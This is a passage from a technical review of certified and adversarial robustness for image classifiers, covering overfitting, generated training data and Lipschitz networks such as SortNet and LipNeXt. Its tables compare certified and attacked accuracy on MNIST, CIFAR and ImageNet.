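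Widening the network improved results on test images only slightly. In the following table, the wider CNN7 is four times the usual width on MNIST and twice the usual width on the other datasets.

| Benchmark, radius | Method | Certified, usual width | Certified, wider | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.10% | 98.23% | +0.13 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.20% | 98.32% | +0.12 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.26% | 93.35% | +0.09 |
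| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38% | 93.85% | +0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85% | 56.18% | +0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% | +1.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% | +0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17% | 33.98% | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% | +0.83 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46% | 19.92% | +0.46 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% | +0.15 |

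*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* says that width improves certified accuracy in all settings, but IBP at 8/255 is an exception. Several of the gains may be noise. When Mao and colleagues repeated IBP and SABR training on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.7 points. The consistent direction of the changes is better evidence that width helps than any single result.

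Changing the architecture did not help either. Shi and colleagues trained CNN7 and two residual networks with the same IBP method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Average certified accuracy was 34.42% for CNN7, 34.09% for a Wide-ResNet and 33.09% for a ResNeXt. CNN7 also did best on MNIST and TinyImageNet.

Adversarial training gains much more from size than certified training does, as the 7.6-point spread among the RobustBench networks trained on the same synthetic images showed. Those networks differ in width and depth, and they had far more data than the certified ones. Width alone may not always help. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* cites Wu and colleagues (2021), who found that wider adversarially trained networks have higher ordinary accuracy but less stable predictions under perturbation. Nobody appears to have trained certified networks as large as the RobustBench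 leaders, so the comparison covers only the lower end of the size range.

### Absent and forbidden capacity

A network may do badly because it is too small for the task or because the loss keeps it from using the capacity it has. Size was a limit for a fully connected network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons, which reached 67.71% certified accuracy after IBP training on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. Widening the layers to 400 neurons raised this to 79.89%. Tightness fell only from 0.871 to 0.803, so the loss restricted both networks heavily.

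CNN7's ordinary accuracy under different training losses shows that its size limits it much less. These accuracy figures come from the networks of Mao and colleagues.

| Benchmark, radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial (PGD) | Mixed (MTL-IBP) | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 99.18% | 98.87% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.74% | 98.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 78.82% | 67.49% |
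| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 54.28% | 48.51% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 35.97% | 26.77% |

The architecture is the same in every column, apart from a small change for TinyImageNet, so a lack of neurons can't explain the differences within a row. A lack of neurons may help explain why even ordinary training reaches only 47.96% on TinyImageNet.

The clearest case of IBP training ruling out better weights is CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In the last two columns, the mixed loss has ordinary accuracy 11.3 points higher than IBP and certified accuracy 8.4 points higher. At 8/255, the mixed loss gains 5.8 points of ordinary accuracy with almost the same certified accuracy, 35.41% compared with 35.28%.

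The capacity that the mixed loss itself rules out is harder to estimate. At 8/255, adversarial training gives 24 points more ordinary accuracy than the mixed loss, so CNN7 can represent a more accurate classifier. But verifiers can prove almost nothing about the adversarially trained network. Some of those 24 points may be available only to networks that current verifiers can't handle. If so, a less restrictive loss would not recover them without a better verifier.

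The choice of settings also accounts for part of the difference. Kaulen and colleagues point out that the CTBENCH settings often favour certified accuracy, and that this markedly lowers ordinary accuracy on some benchmarks. A user willing to give up a little certified accuracy could recover some of the lost ordinary accuracy with the same network and method.

Networks trained with different certified methods often fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared CNN7s from six certified training methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. None of the six could be certified on 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, whereas 766 such images would be expected if the failures were independent. They suggest that some images are intrinsically difficult. But all six methods use interval bounds, so a shared restriction on the weights could produce the same pattern.

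The remaining 4,794 images, 47.9% of the test set, each have a certificate from at least one of the six networks. The best single network certifies 35.4%. CNN7 can therefore be certified on many images that the best network misses, but this doesn't show that one set of weights could cover them all. Certifying one image may use capacity that another needs, or small differences between training runs may determine which borderline images get a certificate.

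## Why does certified training underfit while adversarial training overfits?

A network overfits when it does much better on its training images than on new ones, and underfits when it does badly on both. Adversarial training usually overfits, while training on interval bounds tends to underfit because it restricts the weights so heavily. More data can therefore help with overfitting, but does little for a network that can't fit the images it already has.

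### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). At epochs 100 and 150, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by a factor of ten. Shortly after the first cut, the model correctly classified 56.8% of test images under a ten-step PGD attack. By the end of training, this had fallen to 48.6%, although robustness on the training images had kept rising. Accuracy on unaltered test images rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so checking only that accuracy would have missed the problem.

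In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving even after the network has memorised its training set. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on all four datasets they tried, under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. The table shows some of their results, measured as accuracy on test images under PGD.

| Dataset | Norm, radius | Best epoch | End of training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
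| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet drop is the least certain because accuracy varied widely over the last few epochs. On CIFAR-10, reducing the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the decline, and it lowered the peak accuracy. Doubling the network's width raised the best accuracy to 58.2% and the final accuracy to 51.2%, so the larger network was more robust but overfitted almost as much.

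### Remedies for robust overfitting

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch that did best on a separate set of validation images. With 1,000 validation images, Rice and colleagues reached 53.1% robust accuracy on a PreActResNet-18, compared with 53.3% when they chose the epoch using the test set. Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same architecture under the same attack, although Rice and colleagues chose that epoch using the test set.

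Standard remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping. Masking random patches of the training images gave 51.2% accuracy at the end of training, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Heavy penalties on the weights made training and test accuracy match, but only by making both poor. Only adding 500,000 photographs, labelled by an ordinary classifier, clearly improved accuracy, which rose to 59.8% with early stopping.

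Later methods try to make early stopping unnecessary. One common approach averages the weights from many training steps. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) instead rescales the steps and reports no drop between the best and last epochs, even under AutoAttack. Late in training the method shrinks the steps almost to nothing, so it may work largely as automatic early stopping. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) changes the loss to account for the training images being only a sample of all possible images. With this change the test loss fell steadily for 200 epochs, but the final network was still less robust than the one from the best epoch of ordinary PGD training.

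Generated images also reduce overfitting in adversarial training. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* that the difference between the best and last epochs shrinks as adversarial training uses more of these images.

### How well certified networks fit their training images

Papers on certified training rarely report accuracy on the training images, but Altstidl and colleagues give figures for SortNet, the Lipschitz network with the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained it with and without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to discourage memorisation. Each training accuracy below is the test accuracy plus the gap they reported.

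| SortNet | Ordinary accuracy, training | Ordinary accuracy, test | Gap | Certified accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | about 57.5% | 53.38% | 4.16 | 39.72% |
| Without dropout | about 69.0% | 56.09% | 12.89 | 37.44% |

With dropout, SortNet clearly underfits, misclassifying more than 40% of its own training images even when they are unperturbed. Without dropout, it fits them much better, but its certified accuracy on test images falls. Not all certified models underfit, then, since a Lipschitz network can overfit without the extra regularisation. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* found that the regularisation in IBP training comes from the tight bounds themselves, which makes it harder to remove.

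Researchers have disagreed about what limits Lipschitz networks. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) says that fitting the training data generally seems harder than generalising. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, conclude that Lipschitz networks can fit the training images robustly but lack robustness on new images. Training time may explain part of the disagreement, since the earlier experiments ran for 1,000 epochs and the later ones usually for 3,000.

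A network that overfits in this sense doesn't necessarily get worse as training continues. In all the Lipschitz networks that Altstidl and colleagues tested, certified accuracy at the last epoch was within half a percentage point of its best. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall 8.2 points from the best epoch to the last.

Certified training does overfit in another way, when researchers choose settings using the test images. Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP-based methods once on the test set and once on separate validation images. Tuning on the test set almost always gave better trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, and they conclude that published results are substantially inflated.

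### Why robustness can require more data

Prach and Lampert prove that a robust classifier can exist but be practically impossible to learn, even when an accurate one is easy to learn. In their example, each input has d features. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and a hidden rule assigns a label to every combination of them. The sign of the last feature also gives the label, but its magnitude is only a small number δ.

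An ordinary classifier can always be right by using the last feature alone. But an attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the hidden rule. The rule is arbitrary, so knowing the labels of some combinations doesn't help predict the others.

For n training examples, the proof uses d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features. CIFAR-10's training set has 50,000 examples, so a set of that size gives d = 23 and 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. No learner can beat chance on average on the rest, so average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%, although a classifier that applied the correct rule would score 100%.

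Photographs are surely less arbitrary than this rule, so the theorem shows only that such a problem can occur. The experiments give more reason to think it affects real images. Robust accuracy rose with the number of training images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Prach and Lampert also found that an ordinary classifier could do well using only directions in which the images vary very little. A robust classifier can't rely on those directions, because a small perturbation is large compared with the variation along them.

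### Generated images for Lipschitz networks

If lack of data is the problem, generated images should help certified networks too. Altstidl and colleagues tested this on four Lipschitz architectures, two designed for ℓ∞ perturbations and two for ℓ2. They added between 50,000 and 10 million images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, 70% of them generated.

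The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 36/255 for ℓ2. The LOT and GloroNet results are for the largest version of each.

| Network | Norm | No added images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞ | 34.00% | 37.53% | 37.20% | 37.03% | 3.53 |
| SortNet, with dropout | ℓ∞ | 39.72% | 41.23% | 40.35% | 41.32% | 1.60 |
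| SortNet, without dropout | ℓ∞ | 36.50% | 41.76% | 41.52% | 41.78% | 5.28 |
| LOT | ℓ2 | 64.39% | 68.93% | 69.05% | 69.03% | 4.66 |
| GloroNet | ℓ2 | 65.21% | 68.05% | 68.12% | 68.11% | 2.91 |

All four architectures improved. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 5.28 points, but much of it makes up for accuracy lost by removing dropout. The gain is 2.06 points over the paper's best SortNet trained without added images. The resulting 41.78% is 1.39 points above the 40.39% in the headline comparison, which narrows that gap from about 33 points to 32.

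Networks gained more certified accuracy when the added images closed more of the gap between training and test accuracy. SortNet's ordinary accuracy barely changed, so its gain came from certifying larger radii around images, while LOT classified more images correctly but its radii stayed much the same. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy rose from 9.20% to 17.28% for SortNet without dropout but only from 9.36% to 10.47% for ℓ∞-dist Net.

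Altstidl and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they estimate that small changes such as a new random seed can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. The differences between 1 million and 10 million images are mostly smaller than that. By contrast, adversarial training gained about 2.5 points in earlier work when the number of generated images rose from 1 million to 100 million. The comparison is not quite even because that increase was ten times larger, but the certified results show no sign of a further rise.

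A plausible reason for the plateau is that a million images close most of the gap between training and test accuracy. After that, underfitting is again the problem, and accuracy is limited by how well the network can fit even the training images.

### A mixed loss that got worse with more data

In an appendix, Altstidl and colleagues report trying the same approach with MTL-IBP, the mixed loss, at 8/255. The table shows their runs with α = 0.5. Some verification runs hit a 24-hour limit, so several figures in the middle rows cover only part of the test set.

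| Generated images | Ordinary, 260 epochs | Certified, 260 epochs | Ordinary, 520 epochs | Certified, 520 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.69% | 35.08% | 54.68% | 35.95% |
| 100,000 | 57.70% | 32.04% | 55.88% | 34.57% |
| 200,000 | 66.04% | 21.07% | 57.34% | 33.05% |
| 500,000 | 79.31% | 0.34% | 68.63% | 17.57% |
| 1 million | run failed | run failed | 79.10% | 0.54% |
| 5 million | 94.60% | 0.00% | 94.60% | 0.00% |

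They conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data, but the figures suggest a fault in the training schedule instead. An ordinary accuracy of 95% is typical of a network with no robust training. PGD also quickly found errors in many of the networks with zero certified accuracy, although half of the MTL-IBP loss was supposed to be adversarial.

Certified training normally raises the radius gradually from zero, but in these networks it seems never to have got far. Doubling both the images and the epochs, for example from 500,000 images and 260 epochs to 1 million and 520, barely changes the results. This would happen if the software lengthened the increase in proportion to the size of the dataset while the number of training steps stayed the same. Altstidl and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and nobody has confirmed it. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about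 whether mixed losses can use more data.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with single-step attacks can also suffer from catastrophic overfitting, which bound-based losses can prevent. The best-known single-step attack, FGSM, computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This takes much less computation than PGD, but the network can learn to classify the point FGSM picks correctly while still misclassifying other points in the ball. Its accuracy under PGD then falls to almost zero within a few epochs.

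Rice and colleagues distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. Catastrophic overfitting can be seen on the training images by using a stronger attack than the one used in training, while robust overfitting appears only on test images, under the same attack used in training.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, added interval bounds to single-step training in three ways. One was MTL-IBP. Another, Exp-IBP, multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

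Exp-IBP loss = (adversarial loss)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α.

The third, ForwAbs, adds a penalty on a rough estimate of the width of the output intervals. For a network with weight matrices W₁ to Wₙ, it computes

d₁ = 2ε|W₁|1 and dₖ = |Wₖ|dₖ₋₁,

where 1 is a vector of ones, and penalises the sum of the entries of dₙ. This ignores the ReLUs and takes one pass through the network, about half the cost of IBP.

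Interval bounds cover the whole ball, so an error that FGSM misses still raises the loss. Networks with tight bounds also tend to be nearly linear within the ball, where a single step lands close to the worst point. On a PreActResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, training with FGSM alone collapsed about halfway through at a radius of 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. All three methods prevented the collapse at both radii.

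Preventing the collapse doesn't always improve robustness. On CIFAR-100, the three methods stopped it at large radii but lowered average robustness at most of the radii tested. On SVHN at 12/255, MTL-IBP caused a collapse that did not occur without it.

De Palma and colleagues also compared certified methods with multi-step adversarial training on CNN7, using a 160-epoch schedule. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM is FGSM with random noise added before the step, and PGD-5 and PGD-10 are adversarial training with five and ten attack steps.

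| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP beat PGD-10 without using any attack in training. Interval bounds certified 16.56% of images on the IBP network, more than the 15.14% that withstood attack on the PGD-10 network, which reverses the usual gap. IBP's lead at 16/255 is within the margin of error. These accuracies are very low, given that a classifier that gives every image the same label would be certifiably right on 10% of CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the radius where most of the evidence lies, IBP was more than ten points behind PGD-10.

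### When certified training loses the most robustness

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared adversarial training with four certified methods that predate the mixed losses. They attacked every network with an extended AutoAttack, so their results measure lost robustness, not undecided images. The table compares adversarial training with the best of the four in each setting.

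| Dataset | Norm, radius | Adversarial | Best certified method | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 9/255 | 78.3% | 76.7% | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 | 61.4% | 37.0% | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 49.4% | 41.5% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.2% | 32.5% | −2.3 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.4 | 67.9% | 89.6% | −21.7 |

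Under the ℓ2 norm, the loss grows steadily with the radius. Under ℓ∞ it grows at first, but certified training does better at 8/255. A weak adversarial baseline may explain this exception, since the CNN7 that De Palma and colleagues trained with PGD-10 reached 40.14% at the same radius. The adversarial network in this comparison was a small ResNet, and the paper describes 150 epochs of training with no early stopping, so robust overfitting may have lowered its score. De Palma and colleagues also note that the training schedules and optimisers differed between methods.

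To find what widens the gap, De Bartolomeis and colleagues used a synthetic problem in which the two classes lie on concentric spheres in ten dimensions. The difference between the spheres' radii is the margin between the classes. They compared adversarial training with COAP, the relaxation that Lee and colleagues call CAP, and found three factors:

- **Margin.** As the spheres moved closer together, COAP fell up to 35 points behind in robust accuracy and 30 in ordinary accuracy.
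- **Radius.** Larger perturbations widened the gap on the spheres and, under ℓ2, on CIFAR-10.
- **Direction.** They limited the attacker to a few random directions and then allowed more. The more directions there were, the more likely one pointed towards the other class. The gap in robust accuracy grew to as much as 45 points on the spheres, but only 5 on CIFAR-10.

All three factors also increased the number of unstable neurons during training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that this loosens the relaxation until the enlarged set of outputs crosses the boundary between classes, and training then penalises predictions that are in fact robust. This would explain underfitting, but the evidence is a correlation because, as they note, nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed.

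The margin is the only one of the three factors that is a property of the data. It may partly explain why certified training does so well on MNIST, where images of different classes are more than three times as far apart as on CIFAR-10. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, and the experiments on the three factors used COAP, not interval bounds.

### Which remedies carry over

Early stopping is the most effective simple remedy for overfitting in adversarial training, but it barely helps Lipschitz networks, whose last epoch is nearly as good as their best. For the same reason, weight averaging probably helps them little, at least in preventing performance from declining late in training.

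Generated data also helps Lipschitz networks, and it changes which other techniques are useful. Training the largest LOT network for 600 epochs instead of 200 barely changed its certified accuracy without generated images (from 64.53% to 64.39%), but raised it from 67.58% to 69.05% with them. Dropout helped SortNet on the original images but became unnecessary once it had enough generated ones. Altstidl and colleagues found that training on generated images alone gave higher certified accuracy than training on real images alone. In adversarial training, by contrast, accuracy falls when generated images make up much more than 70% of the total.

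Increasing network size helps certified training less than adversarial training. With added data, making LOT four times as deep raised certified accuracy by about one point, and going from the smallest to the largest GloroNet raised it by 1.5 points. Adversarially trained networks on RobustBench gained 7.6 points from a larger architecture with the same synthetic images, although the range of sizes and the norm were different.

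Much less is known about losses based on interval bounds. Stronger regularisation is unlikely to help networks trained with them, which are already too restricted, and the only test of generated data probably had a faulty schedule. Repeating that test with the same gradual increase in radius for every dataset size would show whether more images can help these networks, or whether they first need a loss that lets them fit the images they have.

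## Do Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing narrow the gap?

Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing provide certificates without a convex relaxation. A Lipschitz certificate uses a bound on how fast a network's scores can change, and a smoothing certificate uses a classifier's votes on noisy copies of an image. These methods beat certified ReLU networks in some settings, but a large gap between certified and empirical robustness remains at all but the smallest radii. This suggests that convex relaxations are not the main cause of the lag.

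### A certificate from the logit margin

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, with both changes measured in the same norm. Let M be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the next highest one. Under ℓ∞, a perturbation of size ε can lower the correct logit by at most Lε and raise any other by at most Lε. The prediction is safe as long as 2Lε is less than M, so

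certified radius (ℓ∞) = M / (2L).

Under ℓ2, the squares of the two changes add up to at most (Lε)², so the changes themselves add up to at most √2·Lε, and

certified radius (ℓ2) = M / (√2·L).

If L is 1 and the top two logits are 0.50 and 0.42, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.04. This is more than 8/255 (0.031), so the image is certified at 8/255. If the second logit were 0.45, the radius would be 0.025, and the image would not be certified at 8/255.

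In the two-pixel example, the cat score is 1.2 and the dog score is max(x, y), which has a Lipschitz constant of L = 1. At the centre of the square the margin is 0.7, so the certified radius is 0.35. This is less than the required ½ because the formula allows for a fall in the cat score, even though that score is constant. We can instead use (1.2 − max(x, y))/2 as the cat score and its negative as the dog score. The predictions and the margin stay the same, but L drops to ½. The certified radius is then 0.7, which is exactly how far the pixels would have to move to change the label.

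Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) note in *LiST*, so researchers estimate it by multiplying the layers' constants. For y + ReLU(x − y), the usual encoding of max(x, y), that product is 4, while the true constant is 1. Lipschitz networks avoid such overestimates by keeping every layer's constant at 1 or another fixed value.

### Why standard layers fail under ℓ∞

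*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2022) proves that the Lipschitz constraint severely limits ordinary networks under ℓ∞, meaning networks built from weight matrices and activation functions that act on one neuron at a time. A layer of this kind is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ if the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to at most 1.

The logical OR function shows the problem. Each image has d pixels, each of which is 0 or 1. The all-zero image is labeled "none", and the d images with a single 1 are labeled "some". Any two of these images are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a classifier can be robust at any radius below ½. The logits max(x) for "some" and 1 − max(x) for "none" achieve a certified radius of ½ on every image.

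A standard Lipschitz network can't get past 1/(2d), for the following reasons:

1. Switching on pixel i changes a first-layer neuron by the weight on that pixel. The absolute weights add up to at most 1, so the average change over the d pixels is at most 1/d.
2. A 1-Lipschitz activation can't enlarge this change. Neither can the next layer, because its absolute weights also add up to at most 1. The average change therefore stays at or below 1/d in every layer, including the logits.
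3. The difference between the two logits changes by at most 2/d on average.
4. For a certified radius of r, "none" must lead by 2r on the all-zero image and "some" must lead by 2r on all the others. The difference between the logits must therefore change by at least 4r, which gives r ≤ 1/(2d).

With 100 pixels, the largest possible radius is 0.005 instead of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, such as AND, majority and parity. They also prove that any standard Lipschitz network for the maximum of d pixels has an error of at least ½ − 1/(2d) somewhere on the unit cube, which is almost as large as the maximum error of a network that always outputs ½.

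The maximum was also a problem for convex relaxations, but there a larger network could make the error as small as we like, whereas here no number of neurons helps. The theorem limits what this method can certify, not how robust a network can be, since an unconstrained ReLU network can compute the maximum exactly. Zhang and colleagues expect that better bounds on a whole network's Lipschitz constant would avoid the limit but take more computation.

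### How SortNet avoids the limit

Sorting a list of numbers never enlarges an ℓ∞ change, so a network can sort its values without raising its Lipschitz constant. Each SortNet neuron adds its own offset to every input, applies an activation such as the absolute value, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights again add up to at most 1. A neuron that puts all its weight on the first sorted value computes the maximum.

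An earlier design, GroupSort, usually sorts values only in pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that such networks need a depth of about log₂ d to approximate the maximum of d inputs and a depth proportional to d for some other Boolean functions. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, GroupSort had a certified accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 93.40% for SortNet.

Sorting thousands of values for each neuron would be slow, so SortNet fixes the weights at (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. During training it keeps each input with probability 1 − ρ, sets the others to zero, and takes the maximum. On average, the maximum equals the weighted sum. For the values 5, 3 and 1 with ρ = ½, both the average maximum and the weighted sum are 2.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 = 3.375. Training takes 14 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, and certifying the whole test set takes 8 seconds.

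The table shows the best SortNet results that Zhang and colleagues report. The last column compares them with the best certified CNN7s of De Palma and of Melis and colleagues.

| Benchmark, radius | Ordinary accuracy | PGD attack | Certified accuracy | Difference from CNN7, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.01% | 98.21% | 98.14% | −0.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46% | 94.64% | 93.40% | −0.6 |
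| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% | 57.83% | 56.94% | −8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% | +4.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% | 21.57% | 18.18% | −10.0 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.79% | 11.93% | 9.54% | −4.6 |

SortNet is ahead only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It leads there because it is more robust, not because its verification is tighter, since both kinds of network leave only about one percentage point undecided. Its certified accuracy is almost as high as the 41.62% that De Palma's adversarially trained CNN7 achieves under AutoAttack. The comparison favours SortNet somewhat, since its layer sizes imply more than 100 million trainable parameters, against CNN7's 17.2 million.

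Zhang and colleagues attribute SortNet's gains to its use of sorted values, and certified accuracy did rise when they moved from using only the maximum (ρ = 0) to the full SortNet. Training matters at least as much. The ρ = 0 version is an older design called the ℓ∞-distance net, and its certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06% when its designers changed the training strategy. Altstidl and colleagues later found that training with generated images raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.78%.

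At the smaller radii, SortNet's weakness is its ordinary accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is about 11 points below that of the mixed-loss CNN7 of Mao and colleagues. SortNet is fully connected, so its architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours. Zhang and colleagues suggest convolutional versions as future work.

### Lipschitz networks under ℓ2

Under ℓ2, a layer can mix its inputs without shrinking any change to them, because an orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, preserves the length of every vector. Under ℓ∞, the only square matrices that preserve the size of every change are those that reorder the inputs or flip their signs, so any layer that mixes pixels must shrink some changes. This helps explain why standard layers work much better in ℓ2 Lipschitz networks than in ℓ∞ ones.

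An ℓ2 certificate can still be very loose. Chiron and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different limits on its Lipschitz constant. They ran AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5 but computed certificates at 36/255, or 0.14.

| Limit on L | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked accuracy, 0.5 | Certified accuracy, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
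| 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |

A network that withstands attacks at radius 0.5 also withstands them at 0.14, so the last network should keep at least 32.76% accuracy under attack at the smaller radius, but the certificate proves less than 1%. Relaxing the limit thus has much the same effect as reducing the weight on interval bounds in a mixed loss. In both cases ordinary accuracy rises, and at some point certified accuracy falls much faster than robustness does.

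The slack also grows with the radius. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports both accuracies for one CIFAR-10 network.

| ℓ2 radius | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 82.3% | 78.1% | 4.2 |
| 72/255 | 76.4% | 66.6% | 9.8 |
| 108/255 | 69.6% | 53.5% | 16.1 |

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found similar differences for another architecture, up to 14.1 points at a radius of 108/255 and 21.7 at a radius of 1. A likely reason is that a network's effective Lipschitz constant is smaller than the one in the formula, as *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) suggests. The certificate then understates every radius by some factor, so the error grows with the radius. In the results of Hu, Leino and colleagues,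 certified accuracy falls to about 70% at a radius of 0.25, while accuracy under attack falls to that level only at 0.42. If the attacks are reliable, images with a certified radius of about 0.25 have a true radius roughly 1.7 times as large.

Lipschitz networks also lose some empirical robustness. In the experiments of Chiron and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 61.88% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 0.5, while the most robust Lipschitz network kept 53.04%. The Lipschitz network's ordinary accuracy was also 10 points lower, at 76.93% against 86.99%. They do not report certified accuracy at 0.5, so the share of inputs that were neither certified nor successfully attacked is unknown.

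### Billion-parameter Lipschitz networks

The strongest ℓ2 Lipschitz results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Earlier methods used much of their computation to keep matrices orthogonal. LipNeXt instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by an approximate rotation, then corrects the small accumulated error once per epoch. It also replaces convolutions with a step that shifts some channels by one pixel, which preserves the ℓ2 norm exactly.

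Trained with generated images, the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reaches 92.7% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at a radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. The best earlier network, BRONet from 2025, reached 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% at the same radii with 68 million parameters. The gain is largest at the smallest radius. Without generated images, making LipNeXt still larger raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute to robust overfitting.

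On ImageNet, LipNeXt, a network with two billion parameters, has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%. BRONet had already reached a certified accuracy of 40.7% with 86 million parameters, although it used generated images and LipNeXt did not. Size helps more at a radius of 1, where certified accuracy rose from 14.2% for an earlier 51-million-parameter network to 22.4% for LipNeXt. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at that radius from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Making it deeper stopped helping at 64 layers. These results weaken the idea that certified networks can't benefit from scale, at least under ℓ2. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson don't report accuracy under attack, so their results don't show how much robustness the certificates miss.

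### Randomized smoothing

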